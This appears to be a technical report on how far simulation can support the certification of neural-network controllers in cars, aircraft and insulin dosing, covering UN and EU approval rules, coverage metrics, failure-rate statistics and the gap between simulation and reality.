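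The error on hypoglycaemia is more worrying because, like the braking simulator's error, it understated the danger. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that patients in later closed-loop trials had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients in the 2008 version did. By early 2014, 32 academic research groups had used that version, according to Dalla Man and colleagues.

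*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes the 2017 version of the Virginia and Padova simulator, which covers a full day, whereas earlier versions covered a single meal. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator does not model physical activity, so it tests its dosing method on a different set of virtual patients. Good results in the simulator are therefore not evidence that a controller is safe during exercise.

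### Learned controllers and the same simulator

The simulator is attractive for reinforcement learning because it is fast. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day of treatment takes under two seconds, so one computer could simulate a million days in about three weeks. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* and *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* both apply deep reinforcement learning to insulin dosing in this way, and the second sensibly adds a safety limiter.

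However, these researchers used openly available versions of the simulator. The hybrid controller's developers used Simglucose, a Python rewrite with 30 virtual patients instead of 300, and tested on 20 of them. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains that the practical reason for such a choice is that the original ties algorithms to MathWorks' Simulink. The FDA accepted the simulator that the two universities submitted. A rewrite may be just as good, but someone has to verify its code and compare its results with the original's before relying on that acceptance.

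Training also makes a simulator's errors more harmful. Suppose a network earns points for keeping glucose in range and loses points for hypoglycaemia. In the 2008 version of the simulator, hypoglycaemia is too rare, so the highest-scoring network will probably give more insulin than real patients can tolerate. Engineers who tune a conventional controller in the same simulator can make the same mistake, but they set an explicit safety margin, and a reviewer can ask whether it is wide enough.

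The same thing can happen with the braking simulator. A network that trains at 100 km/h, outside the envelope, could learn to brake as late as the simulator allows, 53.8 metres before the obstacle. The real car needs 59.5 metres, so it would hit the obstacle at about 32 km/h. Varying the brakes' strength during training would make the network more cautious, but this helps only with the quantities that someone thought to vary.

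### Details that nobody validated

Validation compares only the outputs that someone chose to measure. This limitation is manageable for a conventional controller because engineers can list its inputs. The altitude hold has five, and if the simulator reproduces them correctly over time, the controller will respond as it would in the air.

A neural network that processes camera images takes in every pixel, and nobody can list the details it relies on. It might recognise simulated cars by edges sharper than any real camera would record, or by the way the simulator draws the shadow underneath. Measuring stopping distances would not reveal this, because the simulator could model the brakes and road perfectly while the network still detected obstacles differently than it would in the real car.

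Simulated noise can also mislead a network. Kovatchev and colleagues warn that errors in real glucose sensors are correlated from one reading to the next, so adding independent random noise gives unrealistic results. Suppose the typical error is 12 mg/dl. If the errors are independent, averaging nine readings reduces it to 4. If they come from a bad calibration, all nine readings are off by the same 12 mg/dl, and so is the average. A network trained on independent noise may learn to average readings and then trust the result. A reviewer would see the averaging in a conventional controller and ask about calibration, but could not find that step in a network.

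Ciuffo and colleagues assess the test environment separately from any particular driving system. That works if engineers know which features of the world the system uses. They don't know this for an opaque controller, so whether a simulator is accurate enough depends partly on the controller's network.

One remedy is to test the simulator and the network together. The manufacturer records real drives, rebuilds the same scenes in the simulator and runs the frozen network on both. If the network detects a stopped car at 70 metres in the recording and at 85 metres in the simulation, the 15-metre difference counts as simulator error for that network, however realistic the picture looks to a person. The EU regulation allows for this, since it lists detection rate among the possible validation measures. But the result holds only for the network tested. A retrained version may rely on different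 details, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the comparison even if the simulator had not changed.

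## How much simulation counts in approving automated vehicles

Once a manufacturer has shown that its simulator is credible, the authority still has to decide how much of the approval may depend on simulation. Vehicle authorities first accepted simulation for single functions with a numerical pass mark, and later attached more conditions to its use for automated vehicles.

### One function, one pass mark

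Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Under UN Regulation No. 140, testers check it by swerving the car sharply one way and then the other at 80 km/h. The car's rotation must slow to at most 35% of its peak rate one second after the steering returns to straight, and to at most 20% after 1.75 seconds.

A car model may come in dozens of versions with different engines, wheelbases and suspensions. Once one version has passed the physical test, the manufacturer may use simulation to show that the others comply, provided it has validated the simulator against a real vehicle. The simulator only has to predict how a difference such as a heavier engine affects a manoeuvre that engineers have already measured on a very similar car.

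An amendment to UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, extended the use of simulation to another single function. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises to catch their mistakes. It allows virtual testing under credibility principles much like the EU's.

### The European limit for driverless vehicles

A vehicle without a supervising driver has to cope with far more situations than anyone can test on a track. The European Commission gives this complexity as the reason its 2022 regulation supplements performance tests with the manufacturer's documentation, including simulation results. The regulation bars approval on simulation alone and lists physical tests, such as lane keeping and responding to a car that cuts in, which the authority must run or witness. The second addendum to the Commission's guidance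 (European Commission, 2025) explains how authorities should conduct their tests and interpret the ODD.

The regulation sorts driving situations into three kinds:

- Nominal scenarios are the ordinary, foreseeable situations inside the ODD, such as following a lorry.
- Critical scenarios involve rare conditions or weaknesses of the system, such as low sun that dazzles the cameras.
- Failure scenarios begin with a broken component, such as a dead sensor.

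Simulation is most useful for critical and failure scenarios, because testers cannot order low sun on demand or safely disable a sensor in traffic.

The tests that the European Commission added in March 2026 for automated valet parking are a good example of a test list that works. The car drives itself around a parking facility at up to 30 km/h. Testers place an object in its path at eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and just after the top of a downward ramp, and check that the car stops and continues once the path is clear. The car must avoid colliding with anything that crosses or blocks its path, and the authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

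A weakness of the list is that the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A manufacturer whose system overlooks a crawling toddler could declare a larger object and pass, unless the authority objected.

Since 2022, the EU has also limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year under its scheme for small series. This reduces the harm if the evidence behind an approval turns out to be wrong. The Commission lifted the cap for valet parking when it added the test scenarios.

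### Two global regulations and their legal status

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. It adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

There are two texts because governments belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 agreement whose members mostly approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement, and each member has to write it into national law in its own way. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the two share a technical foundation. Both cover systems that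 perform the whole driving task within an ODD, starting at SAE Level 3, where the car drives but may ask a person to take over.

R185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Its six-month objection period began with the notice of 30 July and ends in late January 2027. Even if too few countries object to stop it, any member can still opt out under the United Nations notice by disagreeing or by declaring that it does not intend to apply the regulation from that date.

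Under mutual recognition, countries are expected to accept a car that another country has approved, even if that country accepted the simulator on weak evidence. Governments have therefore set up a workshop on implementation, which first met on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that lists and summarises UN vehicle-regulation documents.

### Every test environment needs credibility

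The global rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual testing tools (UN News, 2026), meet strict credibility criteria. This requirement makes sense for physical tests too, because a foam pedestrian on a test track may reflect radar differently from a person, and a car that stops for the dummy may not stop for a real pedestrian.

The authority can check the manufacturer's account of a simulator's limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes how regulators evaluate whether each environment suits its purpose and ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

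### What a manufacturer has to cover

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes many of the regulation's requirements for scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits if manufacturers take these requirements seriously. Some of the article's commentary goes further than the wording it quotes, such as the claim that "miles driven is not evidence", although real-world testing is one of the regulation's three kinds of test.

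According to the quoted text, the manufacturer must first describe how it finds and generates scenarios, using three methods:

- Data-driven methods take scenarios from recordings, for instance by extracting every cut-in from a year of motorway driving.
- Knowledge-driven methods rely on people, such as a crash investigator who knows that children run out from behind buses.
- Stochastic methods let a program draw random combinations of speeds, gaps and timings.

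The manufacturer then explains how it selected scenarios to cover the ODD and its boundaries, including situations where the system must fall back to a safe stop. It must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to judge whether ODD coverage is reasonable.

The choice of metric matters a lot. For example, a car's ODD might be described by five features: speed (four bands), light (three kinds), road surface (three types), road layout (three types) and events (five, such as a stopped vehicle ahead or a pedestrian crossing).

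| What the manufacturer counts | Items to cover | Fewest scenarios that cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| Single values, such as "wet road" | 18 | 5 |
| Pairs of values, such as "wet road at night" | 128 | 20 |
| Full combinations of all five features | 540 | 540 |

All three rows represent 100% coverage of the same ODD. With the first metric, the car might never meet a pedestrian at night, because one scenario can include the pedestrian and another the darkness. An assessor would therefore learn very little from the percentage alone.

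The regulation, as Foretellix quotes it, allows manufacturers to measure coverage both by the scenarios fed into the tests and by the driving skills the car shows in them. The second measure is a useful addition. Suppose a simulated car cuts in while the automated car happens to be slowing for a junction, so the automated car never has to react. The scenario counts as covered on the input side, but the test hasn't shown how the automated car responds to a cut-in.

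### Adding up three kinds of test

The assessor judges whether the combined coverage from virtual, track and real-world tests is enough to support the manufacturer's claims. In the example above, if the simulator runs all 540 combinations, the track team tests 30 and the road team records 200, combined coverage is 100%, but at least 310 combinations were tested only in simulation.

Simulated runs should count only where the simulator is credible. The braking simulator from the previous section is valid only on dry, level roads. If dry is one of the three surfaces, the simulator can contribute at most 180 of the 540 combinations, however many runs the team makes on the other two surfaces. The team would need a better simulator or physical tests for the rest.

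The quoted passages set no maximum share for simulation. A manufacturer could meet them with a very large simulated share if the assessor found the toolchain credible and the physical tests well chosen. A safety case would be far more informative if it reported the strongest kind of test behind each combination instead of a single figure for combined coverage. The quoted passages don't specify a format, so an assessor would have to ask for this breakdown.

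### A safety case in place of fixed limits

Some earlier rules for automated driving gave exact limits. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes one for a car that cuts in. With conditions about how visible the manoeuvre was, the system must avoid the collision if

time to collision > relative speed ÷ 12 + 0.35

with the time in seconds and the relative speed in metres per second. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car enters its lane at 20 km/h, the limit is about 1.28 seconds, or a gap of 14 metres. The system must avoid a collision when the gap is 15 metres, but not when it is 10. A manufacturer can check this limit in a simulator for thousands of speeds and gaps, and each run has a clear pass or fail.

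The global rules mostly omit such limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

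The standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver. The guidance describes this as a general concept, and the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the standard. For the cut-in at 10 metres, one manufacturer might argue that no careful driver could have stopped, while another might argue that a careful driver would have seen the other car drifting towards the line and slowed early. The second would be setting itself a harder test. The EU's regulation makes a similar comparison when it defines unreasonable risk as a level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

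Flexible criteria suit driverless vehicles because nobody can write a formula for every event on a public road. They also make simulation results harder to judge. A simulator can calculate the gap, the speeds and the time to collision exactly, but someone still has to decide whether the outcome was acceptable. For thousands of runs, the manufacturer has to write that decision into its software as a rule. The assessor should examine that rule as closely as the simulator.

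### When the assessor uses the simulator

The UN's guidance and interpretation document is meant to get authorities to apply the rules in the same way. The May 2026 version explains the requirements, including the credibility framework for simulation, without adding obligations. It is still a draft. Under the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 would consider it informally in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027.

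Assessors run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. In April, according to WP.29's summary, the European Commission proposed letting them run these tests virtually, provided that the tests stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Under the proposal, the scenarios could lie inside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), at its boundary or outside it. For example, if a car's ODD ended at 70 km/h and the braking simulator were valid up to 80 km/h, the assessor could simulate a stop from 75 km/h to see how the car behaves just outside its ODD, but not a stop from 100 km/h.

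Rerunning the manufacturer's simulator can reveal that the manufacturer misreported its results or chose convenient scenarios, but it can't reveal errors in the simulator itself. An assessor who simulates a stop from 80 km/h gets the same 35.3 metres as the manufacturer, even though the real car needs 36.6 metres.

According to WP.29, SAE International proposed changing the text to say that confirmatory testing should verify that the manufacturer's testing is "accurate" instead of "trustworthy". This would be a stricter requirement for simulation, because repeating a simulation shows that the manufacturer reported its results honestly but not that they are accurate. Measuring accuracy requires track tests or an independent simulator with its own validation. SAE proposed an exception for real-world tests, which nobody can replicate precisely.

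GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposal for cases where the assessor finds a failure. Under the proposal, the assessor would pass the results to the manufacturer, which would run the same tests. If the results agree, the manufacturer would develop a remedy. If they differ, the two parties would discuss the discrepancy and agree on the next steps.

This procedure works well for a brake that is too weak, which fails every time. A camera network may fail only in certain light, and the light on a track varies between runs. If the car misses a pedestrian in one run out of ten, a single repeat will show no failure nine times out of ten, and the manufacturer would need 22 repeats for a 90% chance of seeing the failure again. Guidance for learned systems should therefore state how many repeats are enough to dismiss a failure.

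### The position of the United States

The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, so only the GTR concerns it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no federal authority has to decide before sale how much weight to give a simulation. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards through investigations and recalls.

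According to WP.29's session report, the American representative said in January 2026 that the United States was proud of the work on the drafts and would publish the GTR for comment. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with existing federal standards and how they would affect innovation. NHTSA also explained that after adoption, each member is expected to start a process for taking some or all of the GTR into its national rules, and a member that finds it cannot do so tells WP.29 why in writing.

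In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. The consultation will run for at least a year. Possible chapters include safety cases and "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies", the one most likely to deal with simulation. NHTSA has also asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially.

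### How the vehicle rules differ from aviation's

Aviation and vehicle regulators both limit how far simulation can replace tests of the physical product. Aviation authorities give no simulation credit for the compiled program's compatibility with its target computer, and the EU will not approve a driverless vehicle on simulation alone. EASA asks for results on every pair of ODD parameters (the second row of the table above), while the UN rules let the manufacturer choose the coverage metric.

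Aviation and vehicle rules differ most in how the authority looks for unintended functions. DO-178C relies on structural coverage and traceability to check the inside of the software, although neither works on a neural network. The vehicle rules are technology-neutral and set no requirements for a network's internal structure. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval for an end-to-end system, in which a single network handles everything from camera image to driving decision, without explaining how it works. In aviation, the altitude-hold network had no such route to approval at level A.

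The scenarios then have to reveal any unintended functions. Suppose most people standing beside parked vans in the training recordings were drivers unloading parcels, who stayed at the kerb. The network may learn that people next to vans don't step into the road. The manufacturer's scenario list includes crossing pedestrians and parked vans separately, and the car passes every test of each. But it fails when a child steps out from behind an ice-cream van, and the list includes that scenario only if someone thought of it or a random generator happened to produce it.

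Monitoring after sale may catch such a fault, but only once the car has met it on the road. Leading indicators, which track warning signs such as near misses and risky behaviour instead of crashes, could shorten the delay. In a study the European Commission presented in October 2026, researchers tested several indicators on driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This indicator would give little warning of the child behind the van, because the road ahead looks clear until the child appears.

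### Support and doubts

The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) reports that Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research there, welcomed the UN rules' uniform requirements, which apply to any technology and use. He expects them to prevent the fragmented national approaches that had confused developers. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the state agencies that register cars and license drivers, supports the focus on performance instead of prescriptive rules (AAMVA, 2026).

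Others see the regulations as a first draft. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation" of the technology. China's representative said in January that its national regulation, though based on the GTR, would have additional and more detailed provisions. The United Kingdom found that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement.

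In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the problems of end-to-end learned systems, discuss whether they need specific requirements and then consider amendments. Japan is concerned that nobody can see how such a system reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may not find the cause of a crash. These seem the right issues to raise, and resolving them will take time. The group's second phase runs until January 2029, and its terms require any new rules to stay technology-neutral.

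The Netherlands has suggested regulating the company instead of the network. Under its proposed AI management system, manufacturers would control their data, model development, testing and changes through audited processes, and would not need a new approval for each model update. This would suit companies that retrain their models often, but the audited processes would have to include a new comparison of simulated and real drives for every update.

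## What simulated runs can show about a learned controller's failure rate

Under the vehicle rules, a network is judged by its behaviour, and without structural coverage and traceability, aviation reviewers would have to judge it the same way. They can use statistics to calculate how much good behaviour they need to observe before claiming a given failure rate.

DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, because the committee behind its earlier editions found no way to estimate one with enough confidence (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Aviation's best-known target, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, formally excludes software faults.

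A frozen network still has a failure rate in a useful sense. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect for each input, but its surroundings supply the inputs at random, so its errors also occur at random. The altitude-hold network fails on a given flight if the weather and the pilot's selections happen to produce an input it handles badly.

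### Three divided by the number of hours

Suppose that a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it gets through n independent hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A thousand failure-free hours support a claim of fewer than 3 failures per thousand hours. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

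If the controller fails once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n. If the team fixes the fault instead, it has to start counting test hours again. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only another long clean run can rule this out. With ordinary code, an engineer can at least argue that a one-line change doesn't affect the rest. Retraining can change all 4,609 parameters of the altitude-hold network, so the earlier test hours provide very little evidence about the new version.

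Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of such a system would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also fitted a trend to records of bugs found and fixed in six programs, to see whether this could shorten the testing. For one program, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed to meet the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

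Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by reasoning about an observer's beliefs. Someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run cleanly for some number of hours should give even odds that it will run cleanly for the same number again. For this observer, even odds of surviving the next billion hours require a billion clean hours first. A strong prior belief can justify the same odds after less testing, but the claim then rests mainly on that belief. An observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must more or less believe, before testing, that the program will run cleanly for a million hours.

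The one-in-a-billion target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical functions. Weaker targets are much easier to test. Under draft British guidance for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software does better than one failure in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure.

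### How simulation buys hours

Flying three billion hours is infeasible, but simulating them may not be. If a simulator of the aircraft runs 1,000 times faster than real time on one processor core, 1,000 cores would finish in 125 days.

Simulation also makes failures easier to recognise. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether each output is correct often takes longer than producing it. In a simulated flight, the program can detect a controller's failure by checking whether the aircraft strays more than 100 feet from its cruise altitude or gets too close to the ground, so nobody has to know the right climb rate at every moment.

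The formula assumes that the hours are independent and typical of service. Suppose the team flies its 3 billion hours through recorded weather from 1,000 days. If the network mishandles a kind of weather that occurs on one day in 5,000, the recordings will probably not contain it, and repeating them will not add it.

Many simulators are also much slower than this one, especially if they have to draw camera images. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) uses its title phrase to mean that dangerous events hardly ever occur in situations with many variables. Most simulated hours are therefore uneventful driving or flying, so testers have looked for ways to skip them.

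### Importance sampling

The obvious shortcut is to simulate bad weather more often than it occurs. That inflates the failure count, and Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, warn that probabilities from such an accelerated process may mislead. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of the weights of the failed runs

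Each run's weight is the probability of its conditions in real life divided by their probability in the test. If the testers made those conditions 1,000 times more common, the run gets a weight of 1/1,000.

For the altitude hold, suppose one flight in 10,000 meets a severe downdraught, the network loses too much height in 1% of those flights, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then one per million flights. The testers simulate 10,000 flights, half with ordinary weather and half with a forced downdraught.

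| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flights with a downdraught | About 1 | About 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 0.01 | 50 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated failure rate | Almost always 0 | 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in a million |

Ordinary sampling would need 50 million flights to see 50 failures, so importance sampling is 5,000 times faster here.

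This worked because the testers knew where to look. Suppose the network also has an unknown fault that causes an unwanted dive in one of every 100,000 flights in ordinary weather, when the ground-proximity signal flickers. The true rate is now 11 failures per million flights. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary flights, so there is a 95% chance that no such dive occurs and the team still reports about one failure per million. In the other 5% of cases, a single dive with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 per million. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many repeated tests, but nearly every individual estimate would be far from it.

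To choose which situations to test, testers usually use a surrogate model, a stand-in for the controller that predicts which ones are dangerous. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out that if the surrogate misses situations that are unsafe for the real vehicle, the test may underestimate the vehicle's crash rate. This is a particular concern for an opaque controller, because the tester has little basis for predicting where it will fail. Yang and colleagues propose using several surrogates and adjusting the mixture as results come in.

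Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, replace the bare estimate with an upper limit that holds for a finite number of runs:

limit = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight and β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Drawing some runs from ordinary conditions keeps W small. They tried the method on a simulated car that must brake behind another. They chose the starting positions assuming the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then limited it to 3. The gap between their limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ N, whereas the gap with ordinary sampling shrank at about 1 ÷ √N.

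In the altitude-hold test, N is 10,000, W is 2 and β is 5%. The three terms are then 0.000001, 0.0000004 and 0.0017. The estimate is one failure in a million flights, but the guaranteed limit is about one in 580. Nearly all of that limit comes from the last term, which allows for faults like the unwanted dive that the 5,000 ordinary flights may have missed.

More simulated downdraughts would not shrink that term. Even with W at its lowest value of 1, the term is about 8.6 ÷ N, which is worse than the 3 ÷ n from plain failure-free testing. Importance sampling is a very fast way to measure a kind of failure that testers can already provoke, but it does not speed up ruling out other kinds of failure.

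### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without trying to estimate their rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a second learning program to search for them. At each time step, this program chooses the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft. It earns reward for causing a failure and for doing so through likely disturbances.

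The second part of the reward matters because testers can almost always force a failure, for example by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment so that no driver could avoid a crash. The search should instead return the failure most likely to happen in service.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, while the FAA was developing it. They searched simulated encounters between two and three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions and gave the results to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, using a second version of the method that runs both systems side by side and finds cases where only ACAS X fails. The search doesn't require access to either system's internals, and in one form it controls only the simulator's random numbers, so it suits an opaque neural network well.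 *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

A failure found this way is very useful to an engineer. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since it may have looked in the wrong places, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such methods generally can't prove that failures are absent. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) aim at certification and try both to find failures and to estimate the probability of failure. They repeatedly fit a surrogate model to the results so far and use it to predict where the system will fail. Yang's warning about surrogates applies to this method too.

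### The speed-ups reported for driving

The best-known speed-up comes from a 2023 study led by Shuo Feng and Henry Liu at the University of Michigan. They trained the simulated cars around an automated vehicle to make dangerous moves, using only the safety-critical moments in driving data. The automated vehicle was real and drove on test tracks among virtual traffic. The university's account, Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of one thousand.

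The group has since extended the method from single manoeuvres to whole trips. *TeraSim* (2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator built for this purpose, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the statistics. At each moment, the simulator picks the nearby car most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves more common. A lap's weight is the product of the corrections made during it. If a lap contains two moves that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 in real traffic and 1 in 10 in the test, its weight is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

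In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a small urban circuit, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. In a separate test of basic skills, Autoware passed 6 of 14. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had listed. At one roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck when another car nudged in from the side, but only if the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

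However, Autoware was a poor test of the speed-up. It crashed about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would have found plenty of crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would crash about once every 330,000 miles, and the method has to be shown to work at that rate. The simulator also uses a model of human driving, instead of the tested car, to identify dangerous moves. Yang and colleagues warn about cars that fail where a human wouldn't, as Autoware did at the roundabout.

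Liu and colleagues support the realism of their simulated traffic by comparing crash rates. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. But according to the method paper, the developers adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resembled the real statistics. The agreement is therefore at least partly a result of calibration, as it is when the braking simulator is fitted to two measured stops.

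### Why more simulated runs stop helping

All of these methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator. To draw any conclusion about the real aircraft's failure rate, the team has to add a term for the simulation gap.

Call a flight hour faithful if any failure that the controller would have in reality also appears when the simulator reproduces that hour. A real failure must occur either in a faithful hour, in which case the simulator shows it too, or in an unfaithful one. Therefore

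real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of unfaithful hours

Littlewood and Strigini say that, for any model used in a safety argument, an evaluator who can't do better should assume the system fails whenever the model's assumptions are false.

Bounding the second term requires real flights. The team flies the aircraft, reproduces each flight hour in the simulator and looks for differences that could matter. If it finds none in n hours, the rate of unfaithful hours is below 3 ÷ n, by the same formula.

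| Clean simulated hours | Limit on simulated failures, per hour | Real hours compared, no mismatch | Limit on unfaithful hours | Limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.001 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.000001 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.001 in a million |
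| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |

Between the first row and the second, the team simulates a thousand times as much and improves its claim by less than 0.1%. To reach aviation's target it needs billions of real hours, which is what simulation was supposed to save. (Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the sums hold with 90% confidence.)

The bound is pessimistic because the controller would operate without failure through many of the hours when the simulator is unfaithful. The team could claim a smaller term if it knew how often the controller tolerates a mismatch. It could calculate this from the gain for the block diagram, but for the network it would first need the stability evidence that EASA asks for.

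Existing aircraft could supply some of the real hours. Suppose an airline has recordings from 10 million flight hours, and the simulator's altimeter and atmosphere models agree with all of them. The gap in those two models is then below 3 in 10 million hours. That bound is much lower than any test programme could establish, but it is still 300 times the target, and it covers only the conditions that the existing autopilots flew into.

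### Training and testing in the same simulator

Reinforcement learning, which the draft ED-324 leaves out, makes the gap harder to measure. The calculation above uses a fixed rate of unfaithful hours that doesn't depend on the controller, but training steers a network towards the simulator's errors, as it did with the late-braking car.

Suppose the simulated engines change thrust instantly, while real ones take several seconds. A test pilot flies smoothly, so the error affects perhaps 1% of recorded flights. During training, the altitude-hold network learns to hold height to within a foot by reversing its climb command several times a second. With real engines, the thrust would lag behind every reversal and the aircraft would start to oscillate. The simulation is therefore inaccurate for nearly every hour this network flies, even though comparing it with the pilot's flights gave a figure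 of 1%.

Further tests in the same simulator would not reveal the problem. The network could fly 3 billion simulated hours without a failure, because the engines in the test respond instantly, as they did in training. Its high score partly measures how well it has learned the simulator's error.

An accurate simulator may guarantee little about a controller developed with it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a published simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. The simulator is itself a model learned from data. The auditors built a version that predicted unseen data better than the published one up to 100 steps ahead, but none of their versions produced a controller that could walk in a conventional physics simulator. They did not test on a real robot, and they haven't ruled out their own physics model as the cause.

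The audit recommends judging a learned simulator by how well controllers trained in it perform elsewhere, and using prediction error only as a first filter. The best low-effort check it found was to run an already trusted controller in the simulator. For the altitude hold, that would mean running the block-diagram controller in the simulator and comparing its behavior with its service record. But this check would pass the simulator that models the engines as responding instantly, because the block-diagram controller never commands rapid reversals.

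### Separate simulators and randomised conditions

A team can at least test in a different simulator from the one it trained in, ideally one that other people wrote from other data. If the second simulator models the engines realistically, the oscillation appears on the first flight. Suppose the network fails in none of 10,000 flights in the first simulator and in 40 of 10,000 in the second. Either the network relies on an error in the first simulator or the second one is wrong, and the team has to find out which. Comparing the simulators cannot reveal the consequences of an effect that both leave out.

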